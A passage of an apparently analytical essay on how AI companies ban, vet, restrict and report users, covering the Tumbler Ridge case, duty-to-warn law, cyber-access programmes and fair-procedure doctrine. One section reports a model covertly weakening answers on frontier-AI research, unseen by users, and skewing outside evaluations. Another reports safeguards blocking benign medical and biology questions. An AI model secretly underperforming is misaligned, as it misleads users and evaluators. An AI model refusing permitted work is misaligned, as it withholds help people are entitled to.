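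She opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI says it discovered the account only after police had released her name, despite having a system meant to catch banned users who return.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for referrals more flexible. Reviewers now consider that a user may be dangerous even without having discussed a target, means or date in the chat, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She said only that the work on them took place "several months ago", before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and did not get an answer. The date matters because OpenAI could have rechecked old cases as soon as it loosened the criteria. In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to recheck every message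 flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

The parties dispute how OpenAI made the original decision. Families of seven victims sued in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

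British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that the province's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the victims' cases. It argues that most witnesses and much of the evidence are in British Columbia, out of reach of a California subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

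### Whether a company must warn anyone

OpenAI has promised to call the police in some cases, but it does not accept that American law requires it to warn anyone. A woman has sued over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also relied on the First Amendment, but the widow of one of those killed told the court that free speech cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

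American law does not ordinarily require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police held him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

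Unlike a therapist, an AI company has hundreds of millions of users, knows most of them only through a classifier and has never agreed to treat them. But a dozen employees who have read someone's messages about gun violence know much more about that person than they would from a classifier alone. Doe's claim fits *Tarasoff* better than the shooting cases do, because a specific woman had told the company that a specific man was stalking her.

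Her lawyers mostly argue instead that OpenAI's own act put her in danger, which would mean that she doesn't need to prove a special duty to warn. Under California law, people must not expose others to unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. Her lawyers also accuse OpenAI of negligent entrustment, the usual claim against someone who lends a car to a known drunk, for restoring the user's access after cutting it off.

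If courts accept a broad form of this argument, appeals could get worse for other users. A company that restores a flagged user would risk a lawsuit from a victim, while a company that keeps an innocent person banned risks very little, since its terms usually let it close accounts. The safe course would be to reject nearly every appeal on a serious charge. A narrower rule would do less damage by making a company liable only for ignoring a specific warning about an identifiable victim, such as Doe's email in November. The company could then still reverse a doubtful ban in August with little legal risk.

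### People outside the appeal

Statistics like those Anthropic publishes would count the man in Doe's case as one ban, one appeal and perhaps one overturn. Readers would take the overturn as the correction of an error. The Tumbler Ridge ban would look like a success, because the total would not show that the user came back on another account.

Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the users it restores it later bans again. If one in 10,000 of the 42,000 users restored in early 2026 had gone on to threaten somebody, that would be about four people, and nobody outside the company could tell from the total. Counting repeat bans within, say, six months of a reversal would reveal whether reviewers were too generous, but it would miss people like Doe's stalker, whom OpenAI does not seem to have banned again until her lawyers intervened.

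An appeal is between the user and the company. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that the company reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome" and does not mention hearing from anyone the user may have harmed. Courts have partly moved away from this model. American states commonly notify crime victims before a prisoner's release and let them speak at a parole hearing.

That would be hard to copy exactly. Doe had not complained to OpenAI when it reversed the August ban, so the company could have consulted her only by finding her name in the man's chats and contacting her. Doing so would have disclosed a private conversation based on a charge the company had just withdrawn. Abusers can also file reports, and a stalker might try to get his victim banned, so giving complainants a veto would be a mistake.

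Once a named person has complained, a company could take the more modest step of having someone other than the original reviewer read the complaint alongside the account's history. It could then send the complainant a decision and let them ask for one further review. In Doe's case, one person would have seen the "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag, the strange August emails and her own report, and the review would have taken OpenAI perhaps an hour.

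### Reports to the police

A user whom an AI company reports to the police may never find out. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or there is an emergency or other exceptional reason. But the promise covers only government demands, not cases in which OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative. The April rules on violence contain no promise of notice in those cases either.

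There is an obvious reason not to warn someone who may be about to attack a school, but it is a weaker reason for never telling them. OpenAI already notifies users of some government demands after a court's secrecy order expires. It could also give users delayed notice of its own referrals to the police, for instance after six months unless the police object. Someone whom officers questioned over a misunderstood short story could then at least correct the company's record.

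OpenAI does not publish the number of its referrals. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports that governments made 620 requests for account data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year, they made 10 emergency requests, and OpenAI disclosed data in one of those cases. These figures don't include users whose information OpenAI volunteered.

The number matters because mass violence is rare. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and one in a million, or 500 people, is planning an attack. If the company's checks wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the rest, the police would also receive the names of about 50,000 innocent people. Human review should greatly reduce that figure, but telling a plan from a novel or a frightened teenager's fantasy is difficult, and loosening the threshold, as OpenAI has done, makes it harder. Police visits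 can also go badly, particularly for people who are mentally ill.

Public opinion on reporting users to the police has shifted with events. In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers might pass threats to the police, and Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that users were furious. Six months later the company was in trouble for not having alerted the police. Even after Tumbler Ridge, Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Canada should ask for openness about how companies make these decisions instead of more reports. Van Dort wants a legal framework for reporting serious threats. Under both approaches, OpenAI would have to explain its threshold for reporting, which in 2025 it set by itself and applied in private.

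### Child-abuse reports and the Fourth Amendment

American companies do not have this choice about sexual images of children. Federal law requires online services that learn of apparent cases to report them to the child-abuse clearing house, which reviews the reports and passes them to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports and Anthropic 15,079. The number of people reported may be lower, because a company may file several reports about one user or one image, as OpenAI explains in an earlier report.

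The chance of a mistake depends on how the company found the material. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which software compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued, according to Anthropic. A classifier is more likely to flag an innocent image, such as a parent's photograph of a rash taken to show a doctor. Neither company's totals show how many of the people it reported had done nothing wrong.

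The Fourth Amendment restricts searches only by the government and those acting for it, so a company can generally scan its own service without a warrant. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter recognised one image attached to a customer's email, and AOL forwarded the email to the clearing house. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments without a warrant. The federal appeals court in Denver held that the clearing house was a governmental entity, because Congress had given it special duties and powers over these reports, and that even if it was not, it had acted as the government's agent. The analyst had therefore carried out a government search that went beyond what AOL had seen. Ackerman's conviction was still upheld, because the courts later excused the search as a good-faith mistake.

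The ruling did not make AOL a government actor. Federal law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it, and courts have generally accepted that companies scan for their own reasons. So even if the clearing house counts as government when it opens a file, the company's ban is still a private act, and *Ackerman* doesn't help the user get a hearing about it.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts disagree. Where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies, human review oddly reduces a user's protection, because police can usually read chats without a warrant if company staff have already read them to check that the classifier was right.

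This also affects proposals to make AI companies look for threats. If Congress ordered companies to scan every conversation for signs of violence, defendants would have a good argument that the scan was a government search that needed a warrant or some other justification. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated private railways' drug tests as government searches because federal rules required some tests and strongly encouraged others. Congress could avoid the problem by following the child-abuse law and requiring companies to report only threats they have already found. But a company could then escape much of the duty by looking less carefully.

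## Who may use Claude Mythos and other restricted models

A user can have an account in good standing and still lack access to much of what a model can do. Anthropic sells its strongest model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can pay for Fable, but its safeguards block or limit work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted customers.

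For most people, the difference between Fable and Mythos is small. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For some professions, though, the difference affects most of the job. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable's safeguards redirect requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), exploit writing and life sciences research to the company's weaker Opus models. The safeguards also caught plenty of harmless work at first. Many people with ordinary questions must have run into them after Fable 5 came out in June, since Anthropic later cut the blocks on benign questions about medicine and elementary biology by 85%.

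The vetting began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a small group of organisations that protect critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was still working on a formal programme to decide who got access. Anthropic has widened access since then, apart from the June shutdown, and extended its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos in October.

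### Who may apply

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access.

| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
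| Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a registration number and attest to their own security controls. For Red Team access, Anthropic also wants proof of competence that it can check independently, such as a testing accreditation. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

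The freelance security tester from the earlier example, who tests clients' websites with their written consent, would struggle to qualify under these rules. That work needs Red Team access, which individuals cannot get. The tester could register a business, but a small firm without an accreditation must be at least a year old and have two certified testers, and this one would have only one. The business might still qualify if it has a recent credit in its own name in the CVE catalogue, the public list of software flaws. Anthropic would then have to approve the client service separately.

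An honest and capable applicant could be refused access for reasons unrelated to honesty or skill. The defence of such rules is that they are quick to apply and that compliance is hard to fake. A reviewer who judged each applicant's character would take longer and make less predictable mistakes.

Anthropic makes the decisions itself at the first two levels. It reviews every Specialized application "in depth in collaboration with the US government", and it developed its separate programme for life scientists with the government too. A rejected Specialized applicant could have a better state action argument than almost any other AI user if officials had a real say in the rejection. The applicant would still need a protected interest under *Roth*, and someone who has never had access would struggle to show one.

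### After a refusal

Anthropic emails applicants a decision or a request for more information. It does not promise reasons for a refusal or offer an appeal. Rejected applicants keep their existing access and can apply again after seven days, which the company recommends if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. This is fairly generous, but applicants who don't know why they were refused have to guess what to strengthen.

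An October version of the same help page listed reasons Anthropic might turn an organisation away, including the nature of its work, whether Anthropic could verify it, and the level it had applied for. Anthropic also considered whether a government could compel an applicant to share its access, and it took more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It has since removed the list and explained in much more detail what evidence to send. Applicants now know better how to prove their competence, but a firm that Anthropic distrusts because of its home country's laws may keep sending certificates that make no difference.

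The programme has some good features. An applicant who asks for a higher level but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. Applicants can download a copy of what they submitted. Members who think a safeguard has blocked permitted work can send the details through a form, and a team reviews that block, according to a letter from Anthropic that Fintable (2026) posted.

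Members have less protection against losing access altogether. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it does not promise a warning or a chance to reply.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched its version in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*) and now calls it Daybreak. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a level for ordinary defensive work (Daybreak Blue), which individuals may apply for, and a level for advanced testing (Daybreak Red), which is reserved for organisations. Its most capable hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Individuals must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and use a hardware security key. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a vague criterion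 that presumably favours established names.

OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about what rejected applicants will not get, saying that its support staff cannot override a decision or give details about the checks behind it. Applicants may retry verification if the system offers this.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company described being refused access. Anthropic had admitted the researcher to its programme immediately. OpenAI's identity check succeeded, but the researcher then got a message that the applicant couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible. Support answered that the programme did "not support retries or appeals", though the page kept showing a prompt to retry. The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps caused by having first applied for organisational access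 by mistake. Whether or not that was the cause, the message gave two possible reasons, and a failed identity check is easier to fix than an undisclosed finding of ineligibility. Another user, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, gave up after a similar experience and moved to Claude.

People who already have access get somewhat more due process. If OpenAI withdraws approval because a member's plan or security settings no longer qualify, its notice states which requirement changed. OpenAI may also cut off an API user whose traffic looks suspicious. Its *Cybersecurity checks* says that people can contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. If a business labels its end users individually, OpenAI can suspend one of them after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole business may lose access because of what one customer typed.

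### Proving age and identity

Both companies use Persona, an outside firm, to check identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users get several attempts, since most failures come from problems like a blurry photo or an expired card, and can then contact staff through a form. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal.

Age checks can go wrong in a different way, because the company often starts by guessing a user's age. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as account age and the times of day they are active. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), users it estimates to be minors get a version with stricter limits on violent and sexual content. An adult misjudged as a minor can restore full access by confirming their age through Persona,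 for example with a selfie.

This is one of the better remedies in the industry. The user can see the restriction, the question has a definite answer, and a document or photograph can settle it without anybody reading the user's chats. The drawback is that an adult who did nothing wrong must submit a photo of their face or an ID to correct the company's mistake. Some adults have no suitable document, and others use chatbots to discuss the subjects they would least like linked to their name.

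Claude is only for people aged 18 or over, as Times of AI notes, so an adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a minor could lose the whole account and not just some of its features.

### Applicants and licence holders

Licensing law treats people who apply for a licence differently from people who already hold one. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a Georgia clergyman who drove to three rural congregations. A child had cycled into his car, and because he had no insurance, the state moved to suspend his licence without considering whether the accident was his fault. The Court held that once a state has issued a licence, it can't take it away without a fair procedure, because the holder may depend on it for a living.

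An English judge distinguished more sharply between losing a licence and being refused one in *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), a case about a private body, the British Boxing Board of Control. McInnes had applied several times for a boxing manager's licence and wanted a hearing and an explanation of the case against him. The judge held that a person who loses a licence is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. A new applicant is owed only an honest, unbiased decision, because the board has not accused him of anything. People who hold a licence and expect to renew it fall in between.

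The distinction between withdrawing access and refusing it makes sense for AI models. An organisation that has built its daily work around Mythos loses much more when Anthropic withdraws access than a new applicant does when Anthropic refuses it. A withdrawal also normally follows an accusation, whereas an applicant refused for lacking two certified testers has not been accused of anything.

In one case, OpenAI treated existing users as new applicants. After finding a technical fault in its own verification, it removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue members affected, apologised, and told them to apply again under its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. The fault may have let in people who never qualified, and a licensing agency could withdraw licences it had issued by mistake. But the agency would normally first give each holder a chance to show that they had qualified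 all along.

Applicants also have some rights against a government. In *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a man whom New York had kept from practising law because of doubts about his character was entitled to a hearing on the grounds for his rejection. U.S. federal agencies must usually state their grounds briefly when they deny a written application.

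These rules do not bind Anthropic or OpenAI, but they suggest that a refusal for missing paperwork needs only a sentence of explanation, while a refusal on suspicion of crime needs a real opportunity to reply. Both companies currently allow themselves to send the same unexplained refusal in either case. Suspicion is harder to explain, since the details could help a criminal apply again with a better story. But a reason such as "your business registration is less than a year old" seems unlikely to give a criminal useful information.

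### Restrictions without notice

A rejected applicant at least knows about the rejection. In several episodes in 2025 and 2026, companies limited what users got without telling them.

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o found that other models were sometimes answering them. OpenAI was testing a system that moved individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model, and users identified one variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", The Decoder reported. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to the complaints by saying that the switches were temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), though someone who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that subscribers also could not turn the system off.

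Something similar happened in February 2026 with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum post, a user reports selecting GPT-5.3-Codex, noticing that it had become slower and different, and finding from the logs that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. The switch happened again after the user had passed OpenAI's cybersecurity verification. This is one person's account, but it fits how OpenAI's safeguards worked. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, described a classifier that sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2. By the end of April, when he wrote, Codex showed users a notice when this happened.

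The most serious case was Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9 with a 319-page system card, its document of safety disclosures. Readers soon found, in one paragraph, that Fable would deliberately weaken its answers to requests for help building frontier language models, and that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The methods included rewriting the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. By contrast, users saw a message when a cybersecurity or biology request went to another model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

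Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions to the limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" that a company could take away access he relied on "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping the full model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else's. Even people who usually side with Anthropic on safety were critical.

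Anthropic backed down within about a day and apologised. Users would now be able to see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company defended its original choice of a hidden safeguard. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be sturdy, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and so produce "very few false positives". It warned that users might see more mistaken blocks after the change.

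Some users might prefer a very small chance of a secretly weaker answer to frequent visible interruptions. But Anthropic's claim about false positives is hard to trust, because companies learn about them largely from user complaints. People who don't know they were restricted can't report a mistake, so a hidden safeguard will tend to look accurate whether or not it is.

Users who don't know about a restriction can't appeal it, however good the appeal process is. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950) that the right to be heard "has little reality or worth" unless a person knows that the matter is pending. In that case, a bank had used a newspaper advertisement to tell people about proceedings over their trust funds, and the Court found this inadequate for those whose addresses the bank had. A paragraph in a 319-page document is a lot like that advertisement,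 because Anthropic could have shown a message on the user's screen.

Hidden weakening also does harm that an open refusal doesn't, because the user may believe the bad answer instead of looking for help elsewhere. An engineer who asks Fable whether a training method will work might drop a good idea after getting a poor implementation that fails.

A notice does not have to reveal exactly what set off the safeguard. OpenAI now tells users that a request "requires additional safety checks", and its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that such a notice doesn't by itself mean they broke a rule. This is clearly better than silence, but it may still leave people unsure what to do. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer of ordinary business software complained of a warning that identified neither the prompt nor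 the rule. The developer builds login pages, backups and data exports, and did not know which of these to avoid.

### A safe harbour for safety researchers

Researchers who test AI models for dangerous behaviour can be mistaken for misusers, because they have to ask a model to help with a crime to find out whether it will. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that companies' terms and enforcement were deterring independent testers. Midjourney, for example, had banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator reproduced scenes from films.

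Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make a legal promise not to sue or threaten researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for the research. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance so that the promises don't become an excuse for real misuse. A company could also keep control of enforcement, but give reasons for suspending a researcher and let someone independent review the decision. Longpre and colleagues thought companies' own access schemes for researchers were a poor substitute, because a company can choose people it expects to be friendly.

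OpenAI extended its legal promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing a draft. The 2026 access programmes go further in one respect, since independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can now apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic. But these programmes are for people who use a model to find flaws in other software. Anthropic's programme changes only its cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't help someone who wants to test whether Claude will give advice on poisons. Neither company's access rules provide for independent review when a researcher is suspended.

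Independent review would require an outside panel to read private and possibly dangerous conversations, and vetting by universities would favour people who already belong to one. However, there are few safety researchers compared with the millions of accounts that Anthropic bans, so these drawbacks alone are a weak reason to refuse the researchers a review.

Silent restriction creates a problem that the 2024 proposal did not address. If an outside evaluator had measured Fable 5's ability to do AI research in June, nobody would have suspended the evaluator's account or threatened a lawsuit, but Fable's hidden limits might have lowered the score, and the published figure would then have understated the model's ability.

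### Removing the capability for everyone

A company can avoid judging its users if it takes a capability out of the model. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). With this approach, users don't have to show a passport or prove that they have two certified colleagues, and no classifier can mistake them for criminals. Moonshot has also published the model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. Vetting users would have been close to useless, because a company cannot withdraw a file that people already have.

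The drawback is that defenders lose the capability along with attackers, and no evidence they present can restore it. The reduction was also modest. Kimi's predecessor scored 33% on the same test, so even after the reduction the new model is far better at hacking than the one it replaced. A more thorough removal would probably make the model worse at ordinary programming, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much of the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it.

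*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore offers an intermediate form of access, running Mythos in the background and giving the customer only a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic needs to know much less about customers who can't give the model instructions, so it makes fewer judgements that they might contest. The product suits a hospital that wants its software fixed, but not a penetration tester, who has to show the client that an attack works.

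## Fair procedure owed by private companies in California and Germany

Since the nineteenth century, California judges have required private clubs and unions to give people hearings, and in 2021 Germany's highest civil court required something similar of Facebook. In both places the duty comes from private law, so a banned user who relied on it would not have to show state action. The California rule is especially relevant because Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California.

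### From a mutual aid society to an insurer

In 1896 California's supreme court held that a mutual aid society of Swiss immigrants could expel a member only after reasonable notice and a fair chance to defend himself. The member had paid $1,000 into the society's funds. The early cases mostly protected people's money, but *James v. Marinship Corp.* (1944) protected their work. A shipbuilder employed only members of a certain union, which put black workers' jobs at risk by refusing to admit them as full members. The court rejected the union's argument that it could choose its own members, because a union with a monopoly over jobs was less like a golf club than an innkeeper, who had always needed a good reason to turn a traveller away.

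The case of Leon Pinsker, a dentist in Long Beach who practised only orthodontics, turned this into a rule about procedure. In 1959 he applied to join the local orthodontists' society. Its ethics code forbade delegating work to less qualified people, and members reported that he shared patients with his partner, who lacked the training the society required. The membership committee asked him to describe his practice and send copies of his office stationery, then rejected him without mentioning the reports. When he eventually learned the reason, the society reopened his application, and he testified that he stopped sharing patients soon afterwards. In January 1961 it rejected him again. Its only new evidence came from two orthodontists whom an officer had asked about him "while waiting for lunch". They had said that at least one of his colleagues was still at the practice.

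In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the society had to tell Pinsker the charge against him and let him answer it before deciding on his application. The society could choose whether he answered in writing or in person, and did not have to hold anything like a trial. It could also keep its rule and reject him if he was still sharing patients. But it had to consider his application again, because the lawsuit, in which former patients had testified, could not replace a proper decision by the society. The court also stopped calling this duty "due process", because it came from the common law and not from the Constitution.

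Pinsker could legally practise orthodontics without joining the society, but in an earlier ruling on his case the judges had thought it enough that membership was a "practical necessity" for a full career in it. In 1977 the California Supreme Court extended the duty of fair procedure to a hospital that had dismissed a trainee surgeon without notice. He had given up his own practice and moved his family to take the post a year and a half earlier.

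The current test comes from the California Supreme Court's *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co* (2000). MetLife, an insurer, had about 16,000 doctors on its preferred lists, including Louis Potvin, an obstetrician with more than 35 years' experience. Potvin's contract let either side end it, with or without cause, on 30 days' written notice. MetLife dropped him in 1992 and at first told him it needed no reason. When he pressed, it said his record fell short of its standard, which excluded anyone with more than two malpractice suits or $50,000 in payouts. Potvin had faced four suits, one of which settled for $713,000, but all came before MetLife signed him up. He asked for a hearing, and MetLife did not answer. Potvin said he then had to disclose his removal to other insurers, which also dropped him, leaving him with a small fraction of his former patients.

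By four votes to three, the judges held that an insurer owes fair procedure only if it has so much power that being dropped would seriously hamper an ordinary, competent doctor's work in that area or specialty. They sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether MetLife had that much power. Potvin's lost income would count as evidence but not settle the matter, since the test concerns doctors in general. An insurer with that much power can still drop a doctor for business reasons, provided the decision is "both substantively rational and procedurally fair".

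The judges refused to enforce the "without cause" clause in MetLife's contract to the extent that it took away a right to fair procedure. If an AI company reserves the right to close accounts at its sole discretion, a court might likewise refuse to enforce that clause against a user who met the test.

Justice Brown, dissenting, thought the majority had separated the doctrine from monopoly, which had justified it since the days of innkeepers. She considered a limit of two suits an ordinary business judgment, since by Potvin's own account the average obstetrician had been sued 2.3 times. She argued that textile workers get no hearing before a layoff, and that bills to grant doctors these rights had twice failed in the legislature. She also objected that insurers could not predict whether a court would find them powerful enough. AI companies would have the same difficulty, because their market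 shares change much faster than those of insurers.

### Who could use the doctrine against an AI company

A freelance programmer who has lost a Claude account could argue that ordinary programmers can no longer compete without a strong model and that only a few companies sell one. *AI Neutrality*, a proposal from Vanderbilt University (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026), cites estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 88% of spending on model access through programming interfaces. The majority in *Potvin* had a similar concern because it expected a few networks to control most of managed care.

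But the programmer can move to OpenAI or Google the same day, whereas Potvin's removal by one insurer led other insurers to drop him. AI companies do not seem to tell one another which ordinary users they have banned. If they started sharing bans, which might make sense for people suspected of building weapons, a ban from one company could become a ban from all of them, and the programmer's argument would be much stronger.

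A start-up that has built its product on one model has more to lose, since switching can require weeks of testing. But a court would consider the ordinary firm in that trade, and a judge might well find that such a firm keeps a second supplier ready.

The doctrine probably fits the security tester from earlier sections best. The law allows anyone with a client's consent to test a website, as it allowed any dentist to straighten teeth, but Anthropic decides through its access programme who may use its best tools for the work. *Pinsker* also gives new applicants more protection than the English boxing case did. Anthropic could presumably keep its rule about two certified testers, as the orthodontists kept their training rule, if it told rejected applicants that the rule was the reason and let them correct any mistake. The tester would have difficulty showing that access is a necessity, because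 testers can do some of the same work with open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro without anyone's approval.

The doctrine might also cover throttling and blocked capabilities. In *Salkin v. California Dental Assn* (1986), the dental associations accepted that a member facing expulsion was entitled to a fair procedure, but argued that courts should not review lesser penalties. The California Court of Appeal rejected that distinction.

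Casual users would almost certainly lose a fair-procedure claim in California. In *Vaughn v. Barnett* (2011), quoted by the legal research service Alexi, a California appeals court rejected such a claim by people whose removal from office had not affected their economic interests. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and holiday plans is in the same position, and so is someone who uses it for company, although losing access may hurt that person more. Older cases, however, protected members of social and fraternal clubs from expulsion without a hearing. A subscriber could cite them but would have to explain how buying a service is like joining a club.

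No court appears to have applied fair procedure to an online platform. One likely reason is Section 230, a federal statute that overrides many state-law claims against social media companies but may protect AI companies less.

### What Germany's Federal Court of Justice required

On 29 July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided two cases in which Facebook had deleted hostile posts about migrants and temporarily blocked the users who wrote them. *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective* (Etteldorf, 2021) reports that the users had validly accepted Facebook's terms by clicking "I agree" in a pop-up window. The court still held that the terms on deleting posts and blocking accounts were ineffective because they did not give users a fair procedure.

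German basic rights bind the state, and the judges did not hold that these rights bound Facebook directly. But judges are part of the state, so they must take basic rights into account when they interpret the many open-ended phrases in German private law. German lawyers call this indirect effect. Here the phrase came from section 307 of the Civil Code, which makes a company's standard terms void if they put the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage.

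Adelberg (2021), in *Grenzen der Plattformautonomie*, links this approach to earlier decisions of the Constitutional Court. In a 2018 case, a football fan challenged a nationwide stadium ban. The judges let the ban stand, but said organisers who open an event to the public need an objective reason to exclude someone and should normally hear that person first. Adelberg also notes that legal scholars resisted applying this to platforms, and that the appeals courts in Munich and Dresden had taken opposite sides.

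The Federal Court of Justice weighed the users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business. It concluded that Facebook could forbid speech that the criminal law allows, but only if its terms committed it to certain steps. The timing depended on the penalty:

- After deleting a post, Facebook had to tell the user without undue delay.
- Before blocking an account, it had to tell the user that it intended to do so.
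- In both cases it had to give the reason, let the user reply and then make a new decision.

Facebook's terms did not promise any of this, so it had no valid contractual basis for what it had done, whether or not the posts broke its rules, and the users were entitled to have their accounts restored. A few months later, Munich's higher regional court applied the same reasoning and held that users could in principle stop a company from blocking them again if its terms lacked these promises (OLG München, 2021). The court later added that a user who relies on this defect in the terms is not acting in bad faith (OLG München, 2022).

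Härting (2021), a Berlin lawyer, observed in the comment *Facebook* that Facebook had lost both cases but could easily accept the rulings. It kept its rules on hate speech and only had to rewrite the procedure. The Bundestag's research service similarly read the rulings as accepting a platform's own rules in principle if users get information and a right to reply.

The unfair-terms law covers contracts of every kind, so a German customer could use it against an AI company, separately from the rights that the EU's Digital Services Act has since created. Anthropic bans users first and hears them afterwards, which would not satisfy the requirement to hear them before blocking an account, though a court would surely allow exceptions for emergencies such as a hijacked account. It is less clear that a court would apply this requirement to an AI company, because the Facebook users were speaking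 in public and someone who asks Claude to repair a spreadsheet is not. A customer who needed the tool for work could instead invoke occupational freedom, which counted in the company's favour in the Facebook cases.

### Why American contracts give users so little

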